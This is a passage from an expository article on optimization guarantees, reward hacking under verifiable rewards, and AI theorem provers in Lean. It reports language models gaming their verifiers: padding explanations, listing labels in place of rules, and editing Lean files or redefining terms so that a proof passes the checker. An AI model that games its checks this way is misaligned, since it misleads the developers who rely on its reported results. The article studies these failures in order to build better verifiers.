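Heaton and colleagues prove that all five of their formulas for ρ meet the last condition. Under these conditions, the candidates get arbitrarily close to the set of solutions, whatever the learned optimizer proposes. In one test on unfamiliar data, the method needed the standard step only three times. But the theorem does not bound the number of steps needed to get close to a solution. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) obtains bounds for a fixed number of steps by learning only the step sizes and momentum of a standard method, then calculating the worst case for the learned values.

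Without convexity, the guarantee is weaker. Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki (2026), in *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, start from classical methods that combine the current gradient with the previous search direction. A small network may propose the coefficient for this combination when the usual formula fails or progress stalls. The program then adjusts the coefficient, if necessary, so that the new direction d satisfies

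∇f(x)·d ≤ −δ‖∇f(x)‖² and ‖d‖ ≤ κ‖∇f(x)‖

for fixed constants δ and κ. The first condition ensures that d leads downhill steeply enough, and the second limits its length. A step of size a along d must also pass a decrease test,

f(x + ad) ≤ f(x) + ca∇f(x)·d,

with c between 0 and 1. If f has a lower bound and its gradient does not change too fast, every accepted step lowers f by at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇f(x)‖². Since f cannot fall forever, the gradient must shrink to zero.

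A point with zero gradient may not be a global minimum. For example, the function f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has two valleys, and the left one is about 0.6 deeper. A method that settles at the bottom of the right valley satisfies the theorem but has a regret of about 0.6. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and excludes an optional emergency procedure in the software. On 480 test problems, the networks made all six classical methods more robust, although the programs took longer to run.

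The loss of a large neural network is not convex, and engineers estimate it from samples, so even with a guard, these theorems would not guarantee that a learned optimizer finds the best parameters for a language model.

### Learned choices inside an exact search

For problems with a finite number of choices, an exact search can guarantee the best answer. In the knapsack problem, the task is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Suppose the limit is 7 and there are three items:

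| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 |

A trained system might have learned to take the most valuable item first, because this worked well on most of its training problems. It takes A, which leaves room for a weight of 2. Neither of the other items fits, so it scores 10.

Branch-and-bound is an exact method that splits a problem into cases and calculates an upper limit on the value of each. For the knapsack, the program calculates this limit by allowing items to be cut into pieces. A and C are worth 2 per unit of weight and B is worth 1.75, so the best filling is all of A and two thirds of C, worth 14. Cutting is optional, so this calculation also covers every selection of whole items, and none of them can be worth more than 14.

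The program next splits on C, the item that it had to cut. With C in the knapsack there is room for four fifths of A, and the limit is still 14, so it splits this case again on A. This leaves three cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| With C and A | The two items weigh 8, which is too much |
| With C, without A | B also fits, for a total weight of 7 and a value of 13 |
| Without C | All of A and half of B would be worth 13.5, so whole items are worth at most 13 |

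Every possible selection falls into one of these cases, and none of them allows more than 13. The search has therefore proved that B and C is the best selection.

The order of the splits affects only the amount of work. Splitting on C first creates five problems, including the original one, while splitting on B first creates at least seven and reaches the same answer, 13. For problems with thousands of variables, a good order can save an enormous amount of time, so researchers train networks to choose the splits. A network can learn to imitate strong branching, a hand-designed rule that tries many possible splits and picks the one that lowers the limits most. Strong branching usually chooses well but is slow, and a network can approximate it with less computation.

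A poor network can make the search too slow to finish. If the search does finish, its answer is correct as long as the splits cover every possibility, the program calculates the limits correctly, and it discards a case only when the limit rules out an improvement. If the network could also discard cases that merely look unpromising, a finished search could return the wrong answer. For example, the network might discard every selection without A, and the search would then report 10 as the best value.

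### Valid answers and best answers

A very simple program can check the trained system's answer to the knapsack problem. It adds up the weights, confirms that the total is within the limit, and calculates the value as 10. It cannot calculate the regret of 3, because that requires knowing that the highest possible value is 13.

For some problems, it is easy to prove that a solution is optimal. To prove that a route is the shortest, someone can give every junction a number so that the numbers at the two ends of any road differ by no more than the road's length. Any route between two places is then at least as long as the difference between their numbers. If the proposed route has exactly that length, it is the shortest. A program can check the numbers with one comparison per road, and standard route-finding algorithms produce suitable numbers as they run.

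Strongly convex functions also allow a cheap certificate. If the curvature is at least m everywhere, the regret at x satisfies

f(x) − f⋆ ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖² / (2m).

A program that knows m can calculate this bound from the gradient alone, regardless of how a learned optimizer arrived at x.

The knapsack problem probably has no such shortcut in general. If every instance had a short proof of optimality, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists doubt. But many instances can still be solved when the weights are whole numbers and the limit is moderate, because a program can fill in a table with the best value for every smaller limit and every shorter list of items. For 100 items and a limit of 10,000, the table has about a million entries, whereas there are about 10³⁰ possible selections. If the limit has 50 digits, the table is far too large to build.

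When a complete proof would take too long, an upper limit can still bound the regret. In the example, the first limit of 14 proves that the trained system's answer of 10 is at most 4 below the best. If the system had proposed B and C, the same limit would have proved a regret of at most 1. Branch-and-bound solvers report this bound on the regret as they run, and users can stop once it is small enough.

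## Does an exact reward prevent reward hacking?

A program can add up the weights and values in a knapsack without error, and developers now train language models using checks like this. If the check always returns the value of the formal objective, a higher measured reward is also a higher true reward, so reward hacking is impossible. But most checks contain errors, and the effect of these errors on training depends on their kind as well as their number.

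### Which rewards are hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other.

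In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. Any switch that raises this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the kitchen if the robot stops cleaning it.

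This changes if the robot may act at random. If it cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, it earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 under the two-room proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof relies on the formula

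J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value is thus a linear function of the visit counts. Unless two linear functions slope in the same direction, some small change in the counts raises one and lowers the other, and stochastic policies allow small changes in every direction.

Considering only near-optimal policies does not help, nor does requiring the policy to pick one action with, say, 99% probability in each state, because both sets still allow such small changes. In a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, every reward has some unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. But the theorem establishes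 only that a safe proxy exists, and an engineer may choose a different one, such as the attic-only proxy. Language models usually sample their answers at random, and training shifts the probabilities gradually, so their developers cannot rely on the finite case.

Even when a pair of reward functions is hackable, training may not find a policy change that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts policies that training would almost certainly never reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

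Earlier experiments mostly studied learned rewards. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one learned reward model as the true objective and optimized for another. Stronger optimization led to a greater loss of true reward.

### How a verifier steers training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers questions, and a program called a verifier checks each answer and returns the reward. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

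Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If all rewards in the group are equal, the question provides no signal.

Suppose the model samples two answers, A with a true reward of 0.9 and B with 0.4. With two answers, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal.

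| Verifier's rewards for A and B | Advantages of A and B | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 1 and −1 | A becomes more likely |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 1 and −1 | A becomes more likely |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | −1 and 1 | B becomes more likely |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | None |

A verifier can therefore give both answers the wrong score and still move the model in the right direction, as long as it ranks the better answer higher. If it ranks the worse answer higher, even by a small margin, the update is just as large but goes in the wrong direction.

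### An experiment with an exact oracle

Researchers seldom know the true reward of each answer, so they usually infer reward hacking from separate tests. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward. A list of rules determines whether an AI agent's use of a tool is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the level of authorization. The model must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can evaluate them all.

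A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is

r⋆ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

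minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features form the only minimal reason, citing exactly those three earns 1. Citing them along with five irrelevant ones gives a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and a reward of about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared this exact verifier with seven degraded ones. Every run in the main experiment started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and lasted 150 steps, with eight sampled answers per step. The initial model had an average true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases from rule lists not used in training. The exact verifier scored every answer in every run, but only the control runs trained on its scores. Where the table has two values, the researchers ran the training twice with different random seeds.

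| Verifier used in training | Flaw | Final true reward | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with this probability | 0.821 | 0 |
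| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |

In the first sufficiency run, the measured reward on the test cases ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other sufficiency run. The recall-only verifier also encouraged padding, and its run ended with a measured reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

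Outcome-only reward failed because the model nearly always stated the right decision. All eight answers usually earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. The model still had plenty to learn about the reasons for the decision, but this verifier could not detect any improvement in them.

The outdated policy did no measurable harm. It scored answers much too low but ranked them nearly correctly. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested verifiers on pairs of prepared explanations to see how often each preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The rate was 50.4% for outcome-only reward, 20.8% for sufficiency, 13.2% for recall-only and at most 4.2% for an outdated policy. This rate helped predict what kind of damage a verifier would do. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that tended to score answers too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as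 those that tended to score them too low.

Training on the exact reward raised the mean true reward to 0.871. It closed the checker gap because the measured reward was the formal objective. However, an explanation that cites exactly one minimal reason scores 1, so the trained models still fell short of that score by 0.129 on average. This shortfall is a learning gap, which longer training might narrow.

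The researchers trained models with at most 4 billion parameters and measured damage on only one family of tasks. When they repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with a second implementation, the final true reward was lower than with exact reward every time, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. They could not explain why the difference was smaller.

The researchers also trained models on real access policies, but this task was so easy that even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and any damage from the flawed verifiers was indistinguishable from zero. When they tested the models from the main experiment on real policies, the model that had learned to pad cited nearly every feature. It still had the highest combined score for precision and recall, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on exact reward, though the differences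 were within the margin of error. Even when a program computes this score exactly, the score can reward padding on some policies, which is a specification gap if people want concise explanations.

### Why reward can rise while correctness falls

Verifiers for mathematics and code are often less exact than people assume, even apart from flaws in proof checkers and program specifications. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes code verifiers that run only the visible tests or accept printed output as evidence of correctness, and proposes searching for such defects before training starts.

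Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed in September what happens when a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′,

where p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change. In their idealized model of training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, p never falls. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever p′ is positive and

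pq′ > (1 − q)p′.

For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 20% to 40%, the probability that an answer is both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%.

To determine when q grows, they compare three directions in the space of the network's parameters. Let c, h and n be the directions that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers. Then q grows exactly when

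(h − c)·(c − n) + q‖h − c‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because wrongly accepted answers have more influence on the update when they are more common. In one simulation, correctness fell throughout when q started at 50%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and kept rising when it started at 10%.

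Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right but contained errors in the earlier digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made hacking easy for the model to find by supplying the hints and first training it on examples of wrongly accepted answers.

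A developer with only the training record could not have discovered this. The record contains the questions, the answers, the verifier's decisions and everything computed from them, all of which would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only this record can detect accepted errors, or guarantee to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. The developer needs some independent information about correctness. When the researchers checked a quarter of accepted answers and used the results to adjust the updates, correctness reached 95.2%.

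### Answers that pass without solving the task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar failure in models already in public use. The models saw descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and had to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave the listed trains the right labels. Some models wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but referred to individual cars by name.

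Helff and colleagues detected these lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a general rule. The test would miss some other shortcuts, such as a list that identified each train by its full description.

Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 lists came from the easier ten of the 20 difficulty levels and 458 from the harder ten. These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so better evidence of the cause comes from a controlled experiment that trained two copies of the same model, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the objects. Only the copy trained with the original verifier increasingly produced answers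 that passed the original check but failed after renaming.

An exact check may also cover only one of the possible answers. In *Honesty Is a Race* by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), models had to say whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, which a program could confirm. No finite set of tests can confirm "correct" in general, so that answer received a fixed reward b without being checked. The researchers did this to imitate bugs that tests miss.

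Suppose the model's proposed inputs succeed with probability p and earn a reward of r when they do. On a buggy function, looking for the bug earns pr on average, while wrongly answering "correct" always earns b. GRPO reinforces whichever answer earns the higher average reward, so the model should learn to look for bugs if pr > b. For one model, p was 0.735 before this training, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

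Across code, logic and mathematics tasks, no run above this threshold ended with the model mostly giving the unchecked answer. Some runs slightly below it also avoided this, because the model got better at earning the checked reward during training. But setting r too high caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

### Is a noisy verifier good enough?

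Some researchers have found that verifier errors do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. For each group of answers, they reversed all the test results with a set probability. At error rates of up to 20%, the average score on validation problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% achieved without errors. It was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. Differences of one or two points are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the plausible range runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

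Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the expected advantage is

(1 − e)A + e(−A) = (1 − 2e)A.

At an error rate of 20%, the average signal still points in the right direction with 60% of its strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using the difference between a verifier's probability of accepting a correct answer and its probability of accepting a wrong one. Errors mainly slow learning if this difference is positive, but wrong answers take over if it is negative. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a difference of 0.5, so training with it should succeed.

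These results concern random errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used verifiers with systematic errors to train two models to add and subtract decimal numbers.

| Verifier's error | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower improvement to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement to a similar level |
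| Rejects every answer in English | Even slower improvement |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

When the verifier rejected answers in English, a model still had to solve the problem to earn a reward. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. A verifier that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous, because a model that can reliably exploit it no longer needs to solve the problem. Once nearly every answer passes, the reward no longer distinguishes between answers and the model stops improving. The "python" verifier did more damage because the model began to write Python-like code and invent its output, and this rewarded behaviour interfered with the arithmetic.

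The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently high or low estimates. Using a correct verifier every tenth step largely restored progress where improvement had stopped early. In the case that collapsed, every tenth step wasn't enough, but every second step was.

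Distinguishing random from systematic errors resolves much of the disagreement. Random errors tend to average out because a model cannot learn to trigger them, but it can learn to trigger systematic errors, which is most harmful when the verifier accepts wrong answers. Error rates from different experiments may also measure different things. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, each of ten features had a 15% chance of being misread, so about 80% of explanations had at least one misread feature (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80).

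Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR amplifies hacking or only preserves what the model did before. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes that this depends on how many questions share the same loophole. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

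Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at an average of 16% and a median of 11%, with large differences between the ten runs. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem in both cases, but true accuracy was 97.4% in the first and 84.0% in the second.

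This happens because all the problems train the same network. Training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer tends to make that answer more likely on other problems too, while training on one that rejects it tends to make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

Step size also mattered, and with a larger step size and a loophole common to all the problems, the wrong share rose by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis about larger models. If it holds for those models, developers should first fix the verifier errors that match mistakes the model makes on many questions. In the multiplication task, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

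### Rubrics for open-ended questions

Many questions in medicine and science have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the model that judged answers during training (the verifier) with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they calculated the weighted share of criteria the verifier had just begun to credit that all three panel models rejected.

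With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, though the panel is not an exact oracle.

The stronger verifier narrowed the checker gap without making the answers better overall. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. After training, answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so even a perfect verifier would have given little weight to these declines.

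## Do AI theorem provers prove what they are asked to prove?

Mathematical proofs allow a much stricter verifier than a rubric. A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic, so a program can check all of it. Mathematicians write such proofs with software called a proof assistant. The one they use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that the main reason to use Lean is its library, Mathlib. According to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and any new proof can build on them.

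### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every object has a type, such as "natural number" or "list". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an object, the proof term, has the right type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof a of A and a proof b of B and returns the pair (b, a). This pair has the right type because b proves B and a proves A. If the function returned (a, b), the check would fail.

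A small program called the kernel does this checking. People and AI models mostly write short commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "use induction", and Lean turns these into a proof term. A faulty tactic normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects any faulty term it produces.

All proofs rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The three standard axioms are that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that objects declared equivalent become equal when grouped together. An author can also write "sorry" where a proof is missing. Lean then shows a warning and records that the theorem depends on a special axiom.

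For a given statement, the formal objective assigns a proof term 1 if the term proves the statement from the permitted axioms, and 0 otherwise. A correct kernel computes this value exactly, whether a person, a language model or a random generator produced the term.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, show that the kernel guarantees only that accepted proofs are valid. If a prover gives up, the statement may still have a proof. They prove that any prover that stops after a computable number of attempts misses infinitely many provable statements, however good its model is, so some learning gap always remains. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of those statements would turn it into a program that decides which statements are provable, and Turing's theorem on halting rules this out.

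### Training and search

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan trained a prover with 560 billion parameters. Training starts with problems in ordinary language, which the model translates into Lean statements. The Lean compiler checks that each statement is well formed. No program can check exactly whether a translation keeps the problem's meaning, so two language models vote on whether it does.

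The model then tries several times to prove the theorem. If every attempt fails, it can run the compiler, read the error messages and revise. If that fails too, it splits the theorem into smaller lemmas and proves those. The team trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed, then applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and repeats the cycle.

With 32 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 4.9% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, when it wrote whole proofs without help. Compiler feedback raised this to 10.4%, and splitting theorems into lemmas raised it to 28.9%. The model solved 41.5% with 118 attempts and a tree search that keeps splitting hard lemmas and drops those the model classifies as unprovable.

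Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, use the compiler's verdict to steer the search. Their program builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary language and has a model write several Lean proofs for each plan. A plan's reward is the share of its proofs that compile, plus a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that acts as a critic. At each branch, the search follows the plan with the highest

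Q + √(2 ln Nₚ / N),

where Q is the plan's average reward, N counts its visits, and Nₚ counts visits to the plan it extends. With 32 attempts per problem, one model solved 26 of 659 PutnamBench problems this way, compared with 18 by plain sampling.

As with the learned choices in branch-and-bound, a bad score from the critic wastes attempts but cannot get a wrong proof accepted, as long as the compiler checks proofs correctly.

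### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Formal proofs used to take people years. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3.

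Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the same theorem, reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had compiled the 13.4 million lines of code and confirmed the result. On a 96-core machine, this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The formalization follows the published proof, so it should hardly change mathematicians' confidence in the theorem, which Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of. He considers it important because it shows that AI can formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics.

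The Riemann hypothesis was an open problem. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof with 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib states the hypothesis roughly as follows:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the known exceptions are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formula also excludes s = 1 because ζ has no value there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

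People had to confirm that this formula, and the definition of ζ behind it, express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They did so before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.

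Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so the checkers worked from an exported file containing only definitions and proofs. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, accepted this file after 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. An older version of con-leche had returned no verdict because it did not support one kind of data type in the proof.

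A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct. By then, Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two programs had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. This theorem has no remaining learning gap, because the AI found a proof with the value 1. We can trust the result because the statement was vetted and the proof was checked, regardless of how the AI was trained.

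### Errors in the formal statement

Few statements have had as much scrutiny as the Riemann hypothesis. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that contains a mistake:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little damage here, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because it creates a specification gap in which the prover can earn full marks for proving a theorem other than the intended one.

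Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such mistakes in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these collections. Many findings are only warnings, and different versions can repeat the same problem. But 398 findings came with a machine-checked certificate of an error, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions.

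Lean's arithmetic conventions are a common cause of misstated problems. In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. So "a − b + b = a" is false when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side equals 3. Another cause is a condition that nothing can satisfy. One problem about the shortest period of a sequence required that the sequence not repeat after any number of steps smaller than the period, but it did not exclude zero steps, after which every sequence repeats. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

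Other statements left out part of the problem, such as when an inequality becomes an equality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the statements and found that defects had made provers' scores too high in some cases and too low in others. The Meituan team also replaced benchmark statements it considered unfaithful, but with translations by its own model.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper.

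Checking a statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but it is no evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

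### Provers that learned to cheat

Even when the statement is right, training may reward an invalid proof. Lean's `apply?` tactic searches Mathlib for a theorem that would complete a proof. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug sometimes let it report success while leaving a gap in the proof. Lean did not show its usual warning, and the theorem never passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list at least three claimed proofs that relied on this bug, all by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning.

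Vamshi and Yang found more false successes when they inspected the axioms behind every proof that this model's 7-billion-parameter version had apparently completed on PutnamBench. The proofs had compiled and did not contain the word "sorry", but some still depended on the axiom that stands in for missing proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, the inspection removed 4 successes from plain sampling and 11 from tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19, respectively. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference between the two methods to tree search itself.

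Meituan's prover found many more loopholes. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of its proofs that passed jumped. The reward program checked only that the file compiled and that the target theorem looked unchanged, so the model could edit everything else in the file. The team wrote a stricter program to compare the whole file with the original problem, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. The table shows the results on 1,024 training problems.

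| Requirements | Trained on with flawed reward | Trained on with repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| It also contains the right theorem | 999 | 702 |
| It also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

The first model produced far fewer valid proofs than the second, although it looks much better when judged by compilation alone. It was reward hacking by exploiting a gap in the checker. The repair didn't entirely remove this behaviour, since 216 of the second model's 715 compiling files failed the later checks.

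The team sorted the tricks into nine patterns. Four change what the problem means, for example by replacing the theorem or redefining a word in it. Two add assumptions that make the proof trivial, and three interfere with how Lean reads or checks the file. In many of these cases the kernel worked correctly. If a file gives "divisible" a new meaning, the kernel can correctly confirm a theorem about that new meaning. The error was in the reward program, which counted the proof as a solution to the original problem.

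### Bugs in the kernel

A mistake in the kernel is more serious because every Lean proof relies on the kernel. If the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, anyone can use it to prove any statement. Programmers call such a mistake a soundness bug. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few soundness bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026.

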